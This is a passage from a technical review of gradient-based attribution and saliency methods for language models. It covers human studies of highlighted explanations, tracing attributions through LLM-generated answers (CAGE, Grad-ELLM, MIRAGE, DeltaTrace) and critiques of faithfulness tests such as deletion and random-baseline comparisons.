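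### Do people notice wrong highlights?

Rahimi and Jain (2022), in *Testing the effectiveness of saliency-based explainability in NLP using randomized survey-based experiments*, took ten product and restaurant reviews that a RoBERTa model had classified as positive or negative. In five of them, they highlighted the five words with the highest vanilla gradient scores. In the other five, they highlighted random words from outside the top five. They then asked 56 people whether the highlighted words strongly suggested the model's classification.

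On average, people judged 6.43 of the ten explanations correctly, which is better than guessing. They accepted 4.02 of the five real explanations (80%), but also 2.59 of the five random ones (52%). Rahimi and Jain suspect that people who see a classification and some highlighted words invent a connection between them.

The survey can't establish this. The real and random highlights were on different reviews, with only five of each, so some of the difference may come from the texts. The model's classifications were also presumably correct, so participants who agreed with a classification may have said yes without considering the highlighted words. Showing the same reviews to two groups, one with real highlights and the other with random ones, would have separated these effects.

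Rahimi and Jain conclude that simple gradients don't help people assess a model. Their results are better evidence about the people than about the gradients, because viewers readily accept random highlights, and any method's highlights would have to outperform those.

People do much better when they have to use the highlighted words to make a decision. In *Evaluating Saliency Explanations in NLP by Crowdsourcing* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2024), crowdworkers saw only the highest-scored words of a text, with dots in place of the rest, and guessed its category. The texts were film reviews, either positive or negative, and news stories on four subjects. A BERT model had classified all of them correctly. Five workers judged each set of words. The table shows how often their most common guess was right when they saw five words.

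| Basis for choosing the words | Film reviews | News stories |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 74% | 79% |
| Vanilla gradient | 75% | 65% |
| Gradient times input | 46% | 61% |
| LIME | 30% | 33% |
| Random choice | 25% | 46% |

Across displays of 5 to 40 words, integrated gradients had the best overall score for both kinds of text. The vanilla gradient was also significantly better than random on both, but gradient times input was not. Here the choice of method made a large difference to people, who couldn't rely on reading the text themselves.

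Highlighting more words didn't always help people recognise a text's category. With integrated gradients, workers sometimes chose the right category after seeing a few words but the wrong one after seeing more. This happened for 28 of the 100 film reviews and 15 of the 100 news stories. For one negative review, they were right with 5 and 10 words and wrong with 20, 30 and 40. Lu and colleagues suggest that added words such as "well" misled them.

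The test doesn't measure whether people notice wrong highlights, because the workers never had the full text to compare them with. It also favours methods that pick words typical of a category. If the model had classified a review by its punctuation, a list of words such as "poor" and "worthless" would have scored better than faithful highlights.

Lu and colleagues repeated the experiment with 400 more workers and texts that the model had classified wrongly. Most of the scores fell sharply. When shown five words chosen by integrated gradients, workers found the correct category for only 21% of the film reviews and 50% of the news stories. Lu and colleagues take this as a sign that the highlights reflect the model's mistakes. They don't report how often workers guessed the same wrong category as the model, which would have been more direct evidence.

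### Catching a reader's wrong answers

An explanation is most valuable to someone using a question-answering tool if it shows them when to reject the answer. In *Human Evaluation of Spoken vs. Visual Explanations for Open-Domain QA*, González, Bansal and colleagues (2020) tested whether explanations help people do this, using a system that searches Wikipedia and passes what it finds to an extractive reader. They hired 75 crowdworkers for each of seven conditions and gave each worker 40 questions with the system's answers, half of them wrong. Workers earned 15 cents for accepting a correct answer, lost 15 cents for accepting a wrong one, and earned nothing for rejecting an answer.

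The explanations were pieces of the passage that contained the answer, not gradient highlights. Each came with the system's confidence, which the researchers had adjusted to match its accuracy more closely.

| What workers received | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
| Spoken answer only | 57.2% |
| Spoken answer and confidence | 68.1% |
| The same, with the sentence containing the answer | 75.6% |
| The same, with the whole passage | 70.4% |
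| Answer, confidence and sentence on screen | 74.7% |
| Answer, confidence and whole passage on screen | 77.6% |

When workers heard one sentence of explanation along with the system's confidence, the share of correct decisions rose by 7.5 percentage points, and they accepted 34% of the wrong answers instead of 40%. With a whole passage on screen they accepted 30%, but part of that gain may come from reading instead of listening, because no group saw only the answer and confidence on screen. The researchers also removed questions that the system had answered correctly but whose passage didn't support the answer, which favoured the explanations.

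González, Bansal and colleagues suggest that the passages helped because they gave people new information. A person classifying a review already has the whole text, so highlights on it add no facts, but a person given only an answer has no way to check it. The study is therefore limited as evidence about highlights, which colour a passage the person can already see. Of the workers who read whole passages on screen, 40% said highlighting key items would make the task easier and faster, but the study didn't test whether it would also make them more accurate.

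Even with explanations, workers accepted about a third of the wrong answers. One researcher sorted the mistakes by cause and found that in 60% to 65% of cases, the explanation made the answer seem plausible without supporting it. For example, the system named Saint Anthony of Padua as the patron saint of adoptive parents and quoted a sentence that described him only as a Portuguese priest.

Another 30% to 35% came from words shared by the question and the passage. When asked how many teams are in baseball's National League, the system answered 30, which the passage gives as the total for two leagues of 15 teams each. Highlighting "teams" and "National League" could make this mistake more tempting by drawing attention to the words that misled both the system and the people.

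Belief bias accounted for only 3% to 5% of the errors. This is compatible with its larger role in the prediction experiments, because people often had no prior belief about these answers and had to judge whether they were true rather than predict a strange reader model's output.

In *QED* (Lamm, Palomaki and colleagues, 2020), raters judged 50 correct and 50 incorrect answers, some of them with highlights that showed how the question and passage were connected. The researchers made the highlights by hand to imitate good explanations from a reader model. González, Bansal and colleagues describe the improvement in raters' accuracy as marginal. If these highlights helped only a little, gradient highlights may not help more.

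Pafla, Larson and Hancock (2024) tested gradient highlights in *Unraveling the Dilemma of AI Errors*. They first asked 40 people to explain answers to SQuAD questions, either by highlighting words or in writing. They then gave 136 other people an AI system's answers, half of which were wrong. Some participants got no explanation with the answers. The others got different kinds, including the human explanations, integrated gradients, text written by ChatGPT, and layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes a score back from the output to the input words.

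Participants found the human highlights more helpful than those from the two machine methods. For correct answers, they also rated human highlights, and highlights on the answer alone, above integrated gradients. The group with integrated gradients gave the lowest ratings for helpfulness and trust but had the highest performance score. The groups without explanations performed better than those with human highlights or ChatGPT's text. These differences in performance were not statistically significant, so they don't show that unpopular highlights are better for people.

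Individual participants who trusted the AI less and were less satisfied with the explanations generally performed better. Pafla and colleagues argue that a good explanation can lead people to accept a wrong answer. They also suggest that participants checked whether the highlights matched their own sense of what was relevant, much like the people who preferred sensible-looking highlights when choosing between reader models.

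Explanations in words can have the same effect. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, Si, Goyal and colleagues had 80 crowdworkers check factual claims. They found that the models helped, except when the models were "convincingly wrong".

Pafla and colleagues note that the system's 50% accuracy may explain part of the link between distrust and performance. If a reader model is right 90% of the time, someone who accepts every answer is wrong on only 10% of the questions, so trusting the model does less harm. The highlights would then have to help people find a few wrong answers among many right ones, and none of these experiments tested whether they can.

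## Gradient attributions for answers written by large language models

An extractive reader can only return words from the passage. Many question-answering systems now use retrieval-augmented generation, in which they search for passages, put them into the prompt of a large language model and have the model write the answer. The model writes one token at a time. At each step it scores every token in its vocabulary, turns the scores into probabilities, picks a token and adds it to its input for the next step. It doesn't produce the start and end scores that an extractive reader does, so anyone computing gradient attributions has to choose another number to differentiate.

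### Choosing what to differentiate

The simplest quantity to differentiate is the score of a single token, such as the first token of the final answer. The formulas for the vanilla gradient, gradient times input and integrated gradients then work as before, with the prompt and everything the model wrote before that token as the input.

Contrastive attribution explains why the model wrote one token and not another. It replaces the score $s_y$ of the chosen token with its lead over an alternative $y'$:

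$$a_i = e_i \cdot \frac{\partial (s_y - s_{y'})}{\partial e_i}$$

Suppose the question is "Where did the Broncos practice?", the model begins its answer with "Stanford", and the alternative is "San", from "San Jose". Two of the question words might get these scores:

| Word | Score for "Stanford" | Score for "San" | Contrastive score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Broncos | 1 | −1 | 2 |

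Plain attribution gives "Where" the stronger colour, because the word makes any place name more likely. Contrastive attribution colours only "Broncos", which makes one of the two places more likely than the other. If the alternative were "February", "Where" would probably matter again, so a viewer needs to know the alternative to interpret the colours. Gradient methods that need a baseline input still need one here, because the alternative is an output, not an input.

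A third choice is to explain the whole response at once. Liang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *DeltaTrace*, add up the log-probabilities of all its tokens:

$$F(x) = \sum_t \log p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $x$ is the prompt and $y_{<t}$ is the part of the response before token $t$. This produces a single map, but if the model writes 200 tokens of reasoning and a one-token answer, only one of the 201 terms comes from the answer.

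### Influence that passes through a generated word

Walker and Ewetz (2025), in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, give an example from MorehopQA, a dataset whose questions require finding facts and then reasoning with them. The question is how many letters come between the first and last letters of a film director's first name. According to the passage, the director is Martha Coolidge, so the answer is four.

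Suppose a simplified model writes "Martha" and then "four". The sentence about the director supplies 0.9 of the influence on "Martha", and the question supplies 0.1. The model then counts the letters in that name, so "Martha" supplies 0.8 of the influence on "four", and the question supplies 0.2.

The gradient of the score for "four" with respect to the director sentence is zero, because "Martha" is already part of the input at that step and the gradient doesn't pass back through the earlier choice of a token. To recover the indirect influence, we can multiply the attributions along the path, which gives the director sentence $0.8 \times 0.9 = 0.72$ and the question $0.2 + 0.8 \times 0.1 = 0.28$.

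Adding up the scores for all the generated words also gives the director sentence some credit, but it treats every generated word as equally important. For example, before answering, the model might also mention that the film is a comedy, which it takes entirely from another sentence.

| Part of the prompt | Scores for "four" alone | Sum over "Martha", "comedy" and "four" | Traced back from "four" |
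|---|---|---|---|
| Director sentence | 0 | 0.9 | 0.72 |
| Genre sentence | 0 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Question | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.28 |

A person looking at the summed scores would pick the genre sentence as the main source of the answer, although the two are unrelated.

Indirect influence also matters in longer exchanges. In *Tokengeist*, Tang, Barke and Agarwal (2026) tested attribution on conversations in which later replies build on earlier ones. One-step methods found 11–38% of the annotated sources, while tracing back through the intermediate turns found 82–94%. The gap suggests that one-step highlights miss a great deal, although the annotated sources aren't necessarily the ones a model used.

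### A 2023 study of chain-of-thought prompting

The two-step example helps explain a puzzling result from Wu, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Analyzing Chain-of-Thought Prompting in Large Language Models via Gradient-based Feature Attributions*. Chain-of-thought prompting leads a model to write out its reasoning before it answers. Wu and colleagues asked whether this makes the important words of a question matter more.

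Their main model was the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J, and they also used two smaller models. They took 50 questions from each of four datasets, covering arithmetic, common sense, coin flips and the sentiment of film reviews. Every prompt began with eight example questions and answers, with or without written reasoning. For each question, they marked the relevant words by hand, such as the numbers in an arithmetic problem. They then computed plain and contrastive versions of gradient length and gradient times input for the first token of the final answer.

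Wu and colleagues expected chain-of-thought prompting to raise the scores of the relevant words. With GPT-J, it lowered them on all four datasets and for all four kinds of score. They suspect that the longer text diluted the scores. Another possible explanation is that the question affected the answer through the written reasoning, as the director sentence does through "Martha", and scores for the answer token alone leave out this indirect effect. In one of their film-review examples, the word "positively" in the model's own reasoning had a high gradient length. The lower scores therefore don't show that the question words mattered less.

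Wu and colleagues also found that the scores varied less with chain-of-thought prompting when they reworded the questions or sampled 20 responses to the same question. They interpret this as greater stability, but smaller scores also tend to vary less in absolute terms. If rewording changes a score from 10 to 6 without chain-of-thought prompting and from 1 to 0.6 with it, the difference shrinks from 4 to 0.4, although both scores fall by 40%. Comparing relative changes would distinguish between these explanations.

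The models were also weak. GPT-J answered one of the 50 arithmetic questions correctly without written reasoning and two with it, so almost all the arithmetic highlights are for wrong answers.

### How CAGE builds its graph

Wu and colleagues scored the reasoning tokens but didn't trace their influence back to the question. Walker and Ewetz do this with a method they call CAGE, short for Context Attribution via Graph Explanations. It can use any attribution method that explains a single prediction:

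1. Apply the chosen method to every generated token, and score all the tokens before it, including those the model wrote itself.
2. Average the scores over each pair of sentences, which gives a table $T$ where $T_{ij}$ is the influence of sentence $j$ on generated sentence $i$.
3. Set negative scores to zero and divide each row by its sum, so that the influences on every generated sentence add up to 1.
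4. Follow all the paths from the answer back to the prompt, multiply the influences along each path, and add up the results.

Step 3 turns the table into the graph's edge weights:

$$A_{ij} = \frac{\max(T_{ij}, 0)}{\sum_k \max(T_{ik}, 0)}$$

Step 4 needs only one matrix formula:

$$Y = A + A^2 + A^3 + \dots = A(I - A)^{-1}$$

$A$ contains the direct influences, $A^2$ the influences through one intermediate sentence, $A^3$ those through two, and so on. The series ends because a sentence can only influence later ones. The row of $Y$ for the answer contains each prompt sentence's total score, and these scores again add up to 1. In the simplified model, the director sentence scores 0.72 and the question scores 0.28. Walker and Ewetz also print a formula for a single row which, read literally, only includes influences through at most one intermediate sentence, whereas the matrix formula also includes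 longer chains.

The normalisation discards the overall size of the raw scores. If a model answers from memory and the passage barely affects it, two sentences might have raw scores of 0.02 and 0.01. CAGE turns these into 0.67 and 0.33, which look like strong evidence that the model used the passage. CAGE also sets negative scores to zero, which removes evidence against an answer.

Because CAGE treats each generated sentence as a unit, it can also credit passage sentences that the final answer doesn't use. Suppose the model writes "Martha Coolidge directed this 2004 comedy", taking the name from one passage sentence and the genre from another. The final answer uses only "Martha", but CAGE credits both passage sentences.

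Walker and Ewetz acknowledge that negative scores can carry information, but found that multiplying them along paths made signs flip and values grow out of control. They tested the normalisation on 100 MorehopQA questions with Qwen 3 8B, using a deletion test in which lower scores are better. With sentence removal as the underlying method, CAGE scored 0.186 with full normalisation and 0.214 with none. With integrated gradients multiplied by attention, it scored 0.351 and 0.354, and dropping only the division by the row sum gave a slightly better 0.346. The claim that relaxing the normalisation consistently makes results worse therefore holds for sentence removal but not for the gradient-based method.

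### CAGE on MorehopQA, Facts and Math

Walker and Ewetz compared CAGE with the usual approach, which scores each generated token directly against the prompt and adds the results. They used two sizes each of Llama 3 and Qwen 3 and three datasets:

- **MorehopQA** has long passages with distracting text and questions like the one about Martha Coolidge.
- **Facts** gives the model nine claims from Wikipedia and asks it to list three. The method has to explain two of the three listed claims.
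- **Math** consists of arithmetic word problems with added sentences that read "Unrelated sentence."

Of the five underlying methods, only integrated gradients and its product with attention use gradients. The other three change the input and rerun the model.

The deletion test replaces prompt sentences with end-of-sequence tokens, starting with the highest-scored, and measures the probability of the original output after each step. A smaller area under the resulting curve means that the probability fell sooner. The table shows this area for MorehopQA.

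| Underlying method | Llama 3 8B, direct | Llama 3 8B, CAGE | Qwen 3 8B, direct | Qwen 3 8B, CAGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.474 | 0.412 | 0.395 | 0.361 |
| Attention times integrated gradients | 0.470 | 0.418 | 0.383 | 0.369 |
| Removing sentences | 0.341 | 0.307 | 0.305 | 0.230 |

With these two models, CAGE did better in all 40 comparisons on MorehopQA and Facts, including those on a second measure that also accounts for the size of the scores. The average gain was 11% and the largest was 30%. The average was also 11% with the smaller models, and on Math it was 16%. Some gains are tiny, such as the change from 0.210 to 0.202 for integrated gradients on Facts with Qwen 3 8B, but gains in all 40 comparisons are unlikely to be due to chance.

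Integrated gradients with CAGE still did worse on MorehopQA than sentence removal without CAGE. Part of this gap may come from the test, which replaces sentences with the same end-of-sequence tokens that the removal method uses to compute its scores.

The average gains of up to 40% reported in the abstract come from a different test on Math, which checks whether each relevant sentence receives between half and one and a half times an equal share of the attribution. When the published results are averaged by type of method, the gain is about 6% for the two methods that use gradients and 63% for the other three. CAGE lost three of 20 comparisons, all with gradient-based methods.

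This coverage test is also too easy to satisfy. In the example Walker and Ewetz show, every second sentence is a distractor. With three relevant sentences and two distractors, a map that scores all five equally gives each 20%. The accepted range is 16.7% to 50%, so a map with no information about the model would get a perfect result.

### What the deletion tests leave open

The deletion tests support tracing influence through the response, but they don't show that the traced paths are right. They check CAGE's ranking of the prompt sentences, and two graphs with different links between the generated sentences can produce the same ranking. A person who uses the graph to follow the model's reasoning relies on those links.

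The result also depends on how the test treats the intermediate sentences. If "Martha" stays in the response, deleting the director sentence doesn't change the probability of "four", so the test counts against a correct explanation. If the test adds up the probabilities of the entire response, it also rewards finding the genre sentence, because deleting that sentence makes "comedy" less likely. Letting the model write a new response after each deletion would show whether the final answer depends on the deleted sentence. Changing "Martha" to another name in the response and checking whether the count changes would test the link between the name and the count.

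One of the Facts examples shows why such checks are needed. When explaining the second and third listed claims, CAGE also highlighted the prompt sentence behind the first. Walker and Ewetz interpret this as the model tracking what it has already listed to avoid repeating it. That is plausible, but CAGE would highlight the same sentence if the first claim affected the later ones for any other reason, such as its style or length.

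### Grad-ELLM

CAGE depends on the quality of the scores it starts with. Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, propose Grad-ELLM, a gradient method for models that write one token at a time. It combines gradients with attention at each step.

Write $v_i$ for the vector that token $i$ supplies to an attention layer and $\lambda_i$ for its attention weight, so that the layer's output at the current position is $o = \sum_i \lambda_i v_i$. Grad-ELLM differentiates the score of the next token, $s_y$, with respect to this output and gives token $i$ the score

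$$H_i = \max\Big(0,\; \sum_c \frac{\partial s_y}{\partial o_c}\, \lambda_i\, v_{ic}\Big)$$

where $c$ runs over the numbers in the vectors. This is gradient times input applied to what token $i$ contributes to the layer, with negative results set to zero. The program adds up the scores from several layers.

Huang and Chan then replace the model's attention weights with looser ones. The model computes a similarity for each token and applies a softmax, which concentrates the weight on a few tokens. Grad-ELLM instead rescales the similarities to run from 0 to 1. For similarities of 4, 2 and 0, the softmax gives weights of about 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02, while rescaling gives 1, 0.5 and 0. Huang and Chan say the looser weights help reveal tokens that the model did not attend to but that resemble the ones it did. This may be useful to a viewer, but it makes the highlights less faithful to what the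 layer computed.

The Grad-ELLM experiments used Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, and included BoolQ, a dataset of passages with yes/no questions. The deletion score in the table measures how readily the model's answer changes as highly scored tokens are removed, so higher is better. The times are for film reviews.

| Method | BoolQ deletion, Llama | BoolQ deletion, Mistral | Seconds per example, Llama |
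|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-ELLM | 0.267 | 0.266 | 0.32 |
| Vanilla gradient | 0.296 | 0.306 | 0.63 |
| Gradient times input | 0.296 | 0.302 | 0.63 |
| Integrated gradients, 16 steps | 0.285 | 0.281 | 6.45 |
| Value Zeroing | 0.249 | 0.258 | 45.20 |
| ReAGent | 0.230 | 0.234 | 17.50 |
| Random scores | 0.229 | 0.234 | |

Grad-ELLM beats random scores on BoolQ, but the much older vanilla gradient does better with both models. Huang and Chan argue that ranking-based tests disadvantage Grad-ELLM because it spreads its scores over many tokens. On their own removal test, which masks tokens at random in proportion to their scores and equalises the expected amount masked, Grad-ELLM had the best BoolQ result with one model and came within 0.001 of the best with the other.

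The dataset with answers longer than one word is TellMeWhy, which asks why characters in short stories did something. Grad-ELLM wasn't the best method on it with either model, whether the test removed the important tokens or kept them. In one of the removal tests, Grad-ELLM scored 0.593 and random attributions scored 0.592.

Even these results may make Grad-ELLM look somewhat better than it is, because Huang and Chan chose the number of layers that performed best for each dataset and model, while most of the other methods ran with default settings. Grad-ELLM also explains each step separately, so on its own it doesn't solve the "Martha" problem.

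### Tracing an answer to retrieved passages

MIRAGE, the method from *Model Internals-based Answer Attribution for Trustworthy Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2024), applies contrastive attribution to retrieved passages. It first finds the answer tokens that depend on the passages by comparing each token's probability with and without them. As *A Dialectic Pipeline for Improving LLM Robustness* (2026) explains, MIRAGE then removes the passages to see which token the model would have preferred, and uses that token as the alternative. The gradient scores point to the passage words that led the model to choose the answer token over this alternative.

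This way of picking an alternative is sensible because it depends on what the passages changed. But MIRAGE keeps the earlier part of the answer in place when it removes the passages. In the simplified example, "Martha" would count as dependent on the passage, but "four" would not, since the model can still count the letters. A user who looked only at the final answer would conclude that it didn't come from the passage.

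*Explainability of Text Processing and Retrieval Methods* (2022, since revised) reports that MIRAGE agrees well with human judgements in several languages. It does better than asking the model to cite its own sources when answers are long, but worse when they are short. In the survey's own tests, the highlighted tokens often looked uninformative, and the survey suggests that such highlights may suit developers better than end users. However, looking uninformative is only weak evidence that the highlights are unfaithful.

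DeltaTrace is closely related to the gradient methods. Liang and colleagues run the model on the original prompt and again with the chosen words replaced by end-of-sequence tokens, keeping the response fixed. At each operation in the network, they replace the gradient with the average slope between the two runs. For $f(x) = 1 - \max(0, 1-x)$, the earlier example with a zero gradient at $x = 2$, the average slope from 0 to 2 is 0.5, and multiplying it by the distance of 2 gives the full change of 1. The scores are signed and add up to the change in the response's log-probability.

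On 48 questions from HotpotQA, Liang and colleagues checked whether each method could find, within 30% of the text, all the sentences that support the answer. With Qwen3-8B, DeltaTrace succeeded on 41 questions, AttnLRP (a version of layer-wise relevance propagation for models with attention) on 42, and masking parts of the input separately on 17. Methods that work backwards through the network clearly did better here than removing parts of the input, unlike in the CAGE experiments, but they are newer than integrated gradients.

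DeltaTrace also did best in the deletion tests on HotpotQA and MorehopQA. Those tests replace words with the same end-of-sequence tokens that DeltaTrace uses for its comparison run, which gives it an advantage over methods with a different baseline.

### Cost and memory

Gradients take much less computation than leave-one-out for an extractive reader, but they can take more for a written answer. Suppose a prompt has 11 sentences and the model responds with nine sentences totalling 200 tokens. Leave-one-out removes each prompt sentence and each of the first eight response sentences in turn. This takes 19 reruns, and each rerun gives new probabilities for all the response tokens after the removed sentence. Integrated gradients with 20 steps for each response token takes 4,000 forward and backward passes.

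Gradient methods are faster when each word is scored individually. In Huang and Chan's timings, Value Zeroing, which blanks out one token at a time, took about 70 times as long as the vanilla gradient. Explaining the whole response as a single sum also reduces computation, since there is only one target. DeltaTrace does this with two forward runs and one backward pass, however many words the prompt contains.

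*Towards Long-Horizon Interpretability* (2026) presents FlashTrace, which computes attribution scores for several response tokens at once and then traces these scores back through the reasoning. The paper claims that FlashTrace is over 130 times as fast as existing methods and that tracing back even one step makes the scores more faithful.

Memory is also a constraint, because a backward pass needs the intermediate results of every layer, which an ordinary rerun can discard as it goes. DeltaTrace saves memory by recomputing these results one layer at a time and processing attention in small blocks, so its extra storage grows in proportion to the length of the text rather than its square. On 16 examples with Qwen3-8B, it took 11.4 seconds and 18.8 GB in total, compared with 12.2 seconds and 21.5 GB for FlashTrace. Liang and colleagues don't report the memory used by methods that only rerun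 the model.

Some researchers avoid gradients for these reasons. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Attributing Response to Context*, identify the important passage sentences by measuring the difference between probability distributions, without gradients or extra training. Gradient methods also require access to a model's weights, so outsiders cannot use them on a closed commercial model. Outsiders can still remove a passage and ask the question again.

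## Testing whether attributions of language models are faithful

Most of the evidence on whether methods such as CAGE and Grad-ELLM are faithful comes from deletion tests, which run the model on damaged text. The result therefore depends on how much of the text the tester damages, how they damage it, and what they compare the result with. Each choice can make a poor attribution look good.

### How much text the test leaves in place

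Some tests blank out words at random instead of deleting a fixed number of top-ranked words. The tester scales the attributions from 0 to 1 and keeps word $i$ with probability $s_i$, its score. If the attribution is faithful, the remaining text should produce nearly the same output as the full text. A companion test keeps each word with probability $1 - s_i$, which tends to remove the highly scored words, so the output should change a lot. In both tests, the tester divides the change in the model's next-token probabilities by the change from blanking the whole input.

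Huang and Chan point out that these tests keep different amounts of text for different methods. The expected number of words kept in the first test is the sum of the scores. A method with large scores therefore keeps more words in the first test and removes more in the second, which improves its results on both tests even if its ranking of the words is no better.

To prevent this, they raise each score to a power $\alpha$, chosen separately for each attribution so that the average equals a target $\pi$:

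$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} s_i^{\alpha} = \pi$$

Here $m$ is the number of words. A power below 1 raises the scores and a power above 1 lowers them, but the words' ranking stays the same. Huang and Chan repeat the test for targets from 5% to 95% and combine the results into one figure.

Suppose a model can answer a four-word question whenever it sees the first word. Attributions A and B both give the first word the highest score and the other three equal scores. Attribution C gives every word the same score, so it contains no information about the model. The target here is 35% of the words, or 1.4 words.

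| Attribution | Original scores | Words kept | Answer survives | Adjusted scores | Words kept | Answer survives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.64, 0.04, 0.04, 0.04 | 0.76 | 64% | 0.8, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 | 1.4 | 80% |
| B | 0.8, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 | 1.4 | 80% | 0.8, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 | 1.4 | 80% |
| C | 0.7, 0.7, 0.7, 0.7 | 2.8 | 70% | 0.35, 0.35, 0.35, 0.35 | 1.4 | 35% |

With the original scores, the uninformative attribution C scores higher than A because it keeps nearly four times as many words. After the adjustment, A and B score the same and C scores much lower.

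The same thing happened with real attributions. The table gives Huang and Chan's results for Llama 3.1 8B on film reviews, in the test that keeps the highly scored words. Higher is better, but the two columns of results use different scales, so only the order within each column matters.

| Method | Words kept without control | Result without control | Result with control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-ELLM | 62 | 0.138 | 0.590 |
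| Random scores | 80 | 0.132 | 0.551 |
| Integrated gradients | 18 | 0.089 | 0.585 |
| Vanilla gradient | 21 | 0.087 | 0.568 |
| Gradient times input | 19 | 0.086 | 0.570 |
| Attention | 17 | 0.052 | 0.603 |
| Value Zeroing | 8 | 0.032 | 0.592 |

Random scores drop from second place to last, while attention and Value Zeroing rise from the bottom two places to the top two. The earlier ranking mostly reflected how many words each method kept.

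Controlling the amount of text makes the comparison fairer but doesn't guarantee that the test measures faithfulness. In the companion test, which removes the highly scored words, random scores still did better than integrated gradients on the same film reviews (0.412 compared with 0.410). With Mistral 7B on single sentences from reviews, random scores had the best result of all nine methods. Either the other attributions were poor or the test can't distinguish good ones from bad, and the scores alone don't show which.

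Huang and Chan also report that attributions beat random scores only when the target is above about 50%. They leave open whether this is because the models need a lot of context or because the methods rank the most important words in the wrong order.

The results on BoolQ, a dataset of yes/no questions about passages, are also hard to interpret. With Llama, Grad-ELLM scored 2.398 in the removal test, so removing some of the words changed the output more than twice as much as blanking the whole input. Random attributions scored 1.888, higher than attention at 1.574. A blank input may sometimes produce the same "true" or "false" as the original, and dividing by the small change from blanking then inflates every score.

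Huang and Chan then tried a version of the tests in which the model keeps the attention weights it computed for the original text. Averaged over the five datasets, Grad-ELLM fell from first place to seventh of nine in the removal test with Llama, though it stayed first with Mistral. Which method ranks first can therefore also depend on whether the test lets the model recompute its attention after a word is removed.

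### Comparing highlighted words with random ones

Random scores were one competitor among nine in those experiments. Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *ICE*, make random words the standard that every explanation has to beat. ICE stands for Intervention-Consistent Explanation, and its basic test has three steps:

1. Keep the 20% of tokens with the highest attributions, and delete or replace the rest.
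2. Measure how much of the model's original confidence survives, on a scale where 1 is the full text and 0 is an empty input.
3. Repeat this with 50 random sets of equally many tokens. The win rate is the share of random sets that the highlighted tokens beat.

Because every set has the same size, no method can gain by keeping more text.

In their example, a model rates "a gorgeous, witty, seductive movie" as positive with a score of 0.78, compared with 0.50 for an empty input. With only "gorgeous" and "seductive" left, the score is 0.72, so the share that survives is

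$$\frac{0.72 - 0.50}{0.78 - 0.50} \approx 0.79$$

If these two words beat 46 of the 50 random sets, the win rate is 92%. The test also gives a p-value, which estimates how often random words would do at least this well:

$$p = \frac{1 + \text{number of random sets that do at least as well}}{50 + 1}$$

Without ties, four random sets do at least as well, so $p = 5/51 \approx 0.10$. Basu and Chakraborty call an explanation faithful if its win rate is above 60%, and this one is well above that. But a result this good would occur by chance about one time in ten, so a single sentence is weak evidence. The main results are more reliable because they average over 500 texts per dataset.

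They tested seven language models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters: GPT-2, LFM2, Llama 3.2, Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Mistral and DeepSeek. In two of the four English tasks, the model judges whether a review is positive. In the third it decides whether one sentence follows from another, and in the fourth it sorts news stories by topic. None of the tasks is question answering. The table shows their win rates with the other tokens deleted, averaged over the seven models. The brackets show how many models had a win rate below 50%, which is worse than random.

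| Task | Attention | Gradient |
|---|---|---|
| Short review sentences | 57% (1) | 47% (5) |
| Long film reviews | 69% (1) | 65% (2) |
| Sentence pairs | 73% (0) | 59% (2) |
| News topics | 56% (2) | 49% (5) |

The highlighted tokens did worse than random ones in 18 of the 56 combinations of model, task and method. Of these 18, 14 used gradients, which is half of all the gradient results. Basu and Chakraborty treat win rates from 50% to 55% as close to random. If these are included, 17 of the 28 gradient results and 9 of the 28 attention results are no clear improvement on chance. Basu and Chakraborty didn't run integrated gradients on the larger models because it needs too much memory.

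The gradient often fails by ranking a function word first. In four review sentences that Basu and Chakraborty show for Llama 3.1, it put a word such as "a" at the top and ignored the adjectives, and its win rate was 0%. But a gradient measures how the model responds to a slight change in a word, while this test measures what the model can do with that word when most of the others are missing. The model may be sensitive to small changes at "a". If so, the high score is a correct gradient, but it would still mislead anyone who took it to mean that "a" made the review positive.

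Some of the low figures also come from models that could hardly do the task. GPT-2's gradient win rate on the sentence pairs was 14.7%, 24.0% or 68.6%, depending on how the instruction was worded. The model chose the right one of three labels only 31% to 34% of the time, which is no better than guessing, and it's not clear what a faithful explanation of a guess should highlight.

Basu and Chakraborty used two question-answering datasets, BoolQ and MultiRC, but tested only an ordinary BERT model. They compared attention, the gradient, integrated gradients and LIME, and found no passage on which any of these methods was significantly better than random. The fifth of the tokens that the methods highlighted preserved only about 6% to 10% of the model's original signal.

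A reported 0% is weaker evidence against the methods than it seems, because the test can hardly detect a moderate effect. The BERT test used 100 random sets, so the smallest possible p-value is 1/101, or about 0.0099. It also applied a standard correction for running many tests. If that correction covers all 500 texts in a dataset, the $k$-th smallest p-value must be at most $0.10 \times k/500$. For $k = 49$ the limit is 0.0098, which is below the smallest possible p-value, so at least 50 passages would have to pass before any could count as significant. The highlights could therefore beat all 100 random sets on 49 passages, when chance alone would produce about five, and the reported figure would still be 0%. The results leave open whether the methods work on questions.

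Basu and Chakraborty also compared highlighted words with human rationales on the sentence-pair task. For three models, the overlap had almost no correlation with the win rate. This supports distinguishing plausible explanations from faithful ones, at least for this task and test.

### Deleting words or replacing them

Deleting the unhighlighted tokens leaves unnatural fragments, so Basu and Chakraborty also tried replacing those tokens with ones from other texts in the same dataset, which keeps the length the same. They filtered out tokens that typically indicate a label, but the filter blocked nothing for the news stories, so words associated with a topic could still appear among the replacements.

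The choice between deletion and replacement can reverse the conclusion. The table shows win rates for some of the combinations.

| Model, task and method | Other tokens deleted | Other tokens replaced |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, sentence pairs, attention | 86.4% | 42.6% |
| Llama 3.2, sentence pairs, gradient | 83.7% | 83.4% |
| Llama 3.2, long reviews, attention | 71.3% | 91.8% |
| Llama 3.1, long reviews, attention | 52.5% | 75.3% |
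| Qwen 2.5, sentence pairs, attention | 77.3% | 77.5% |

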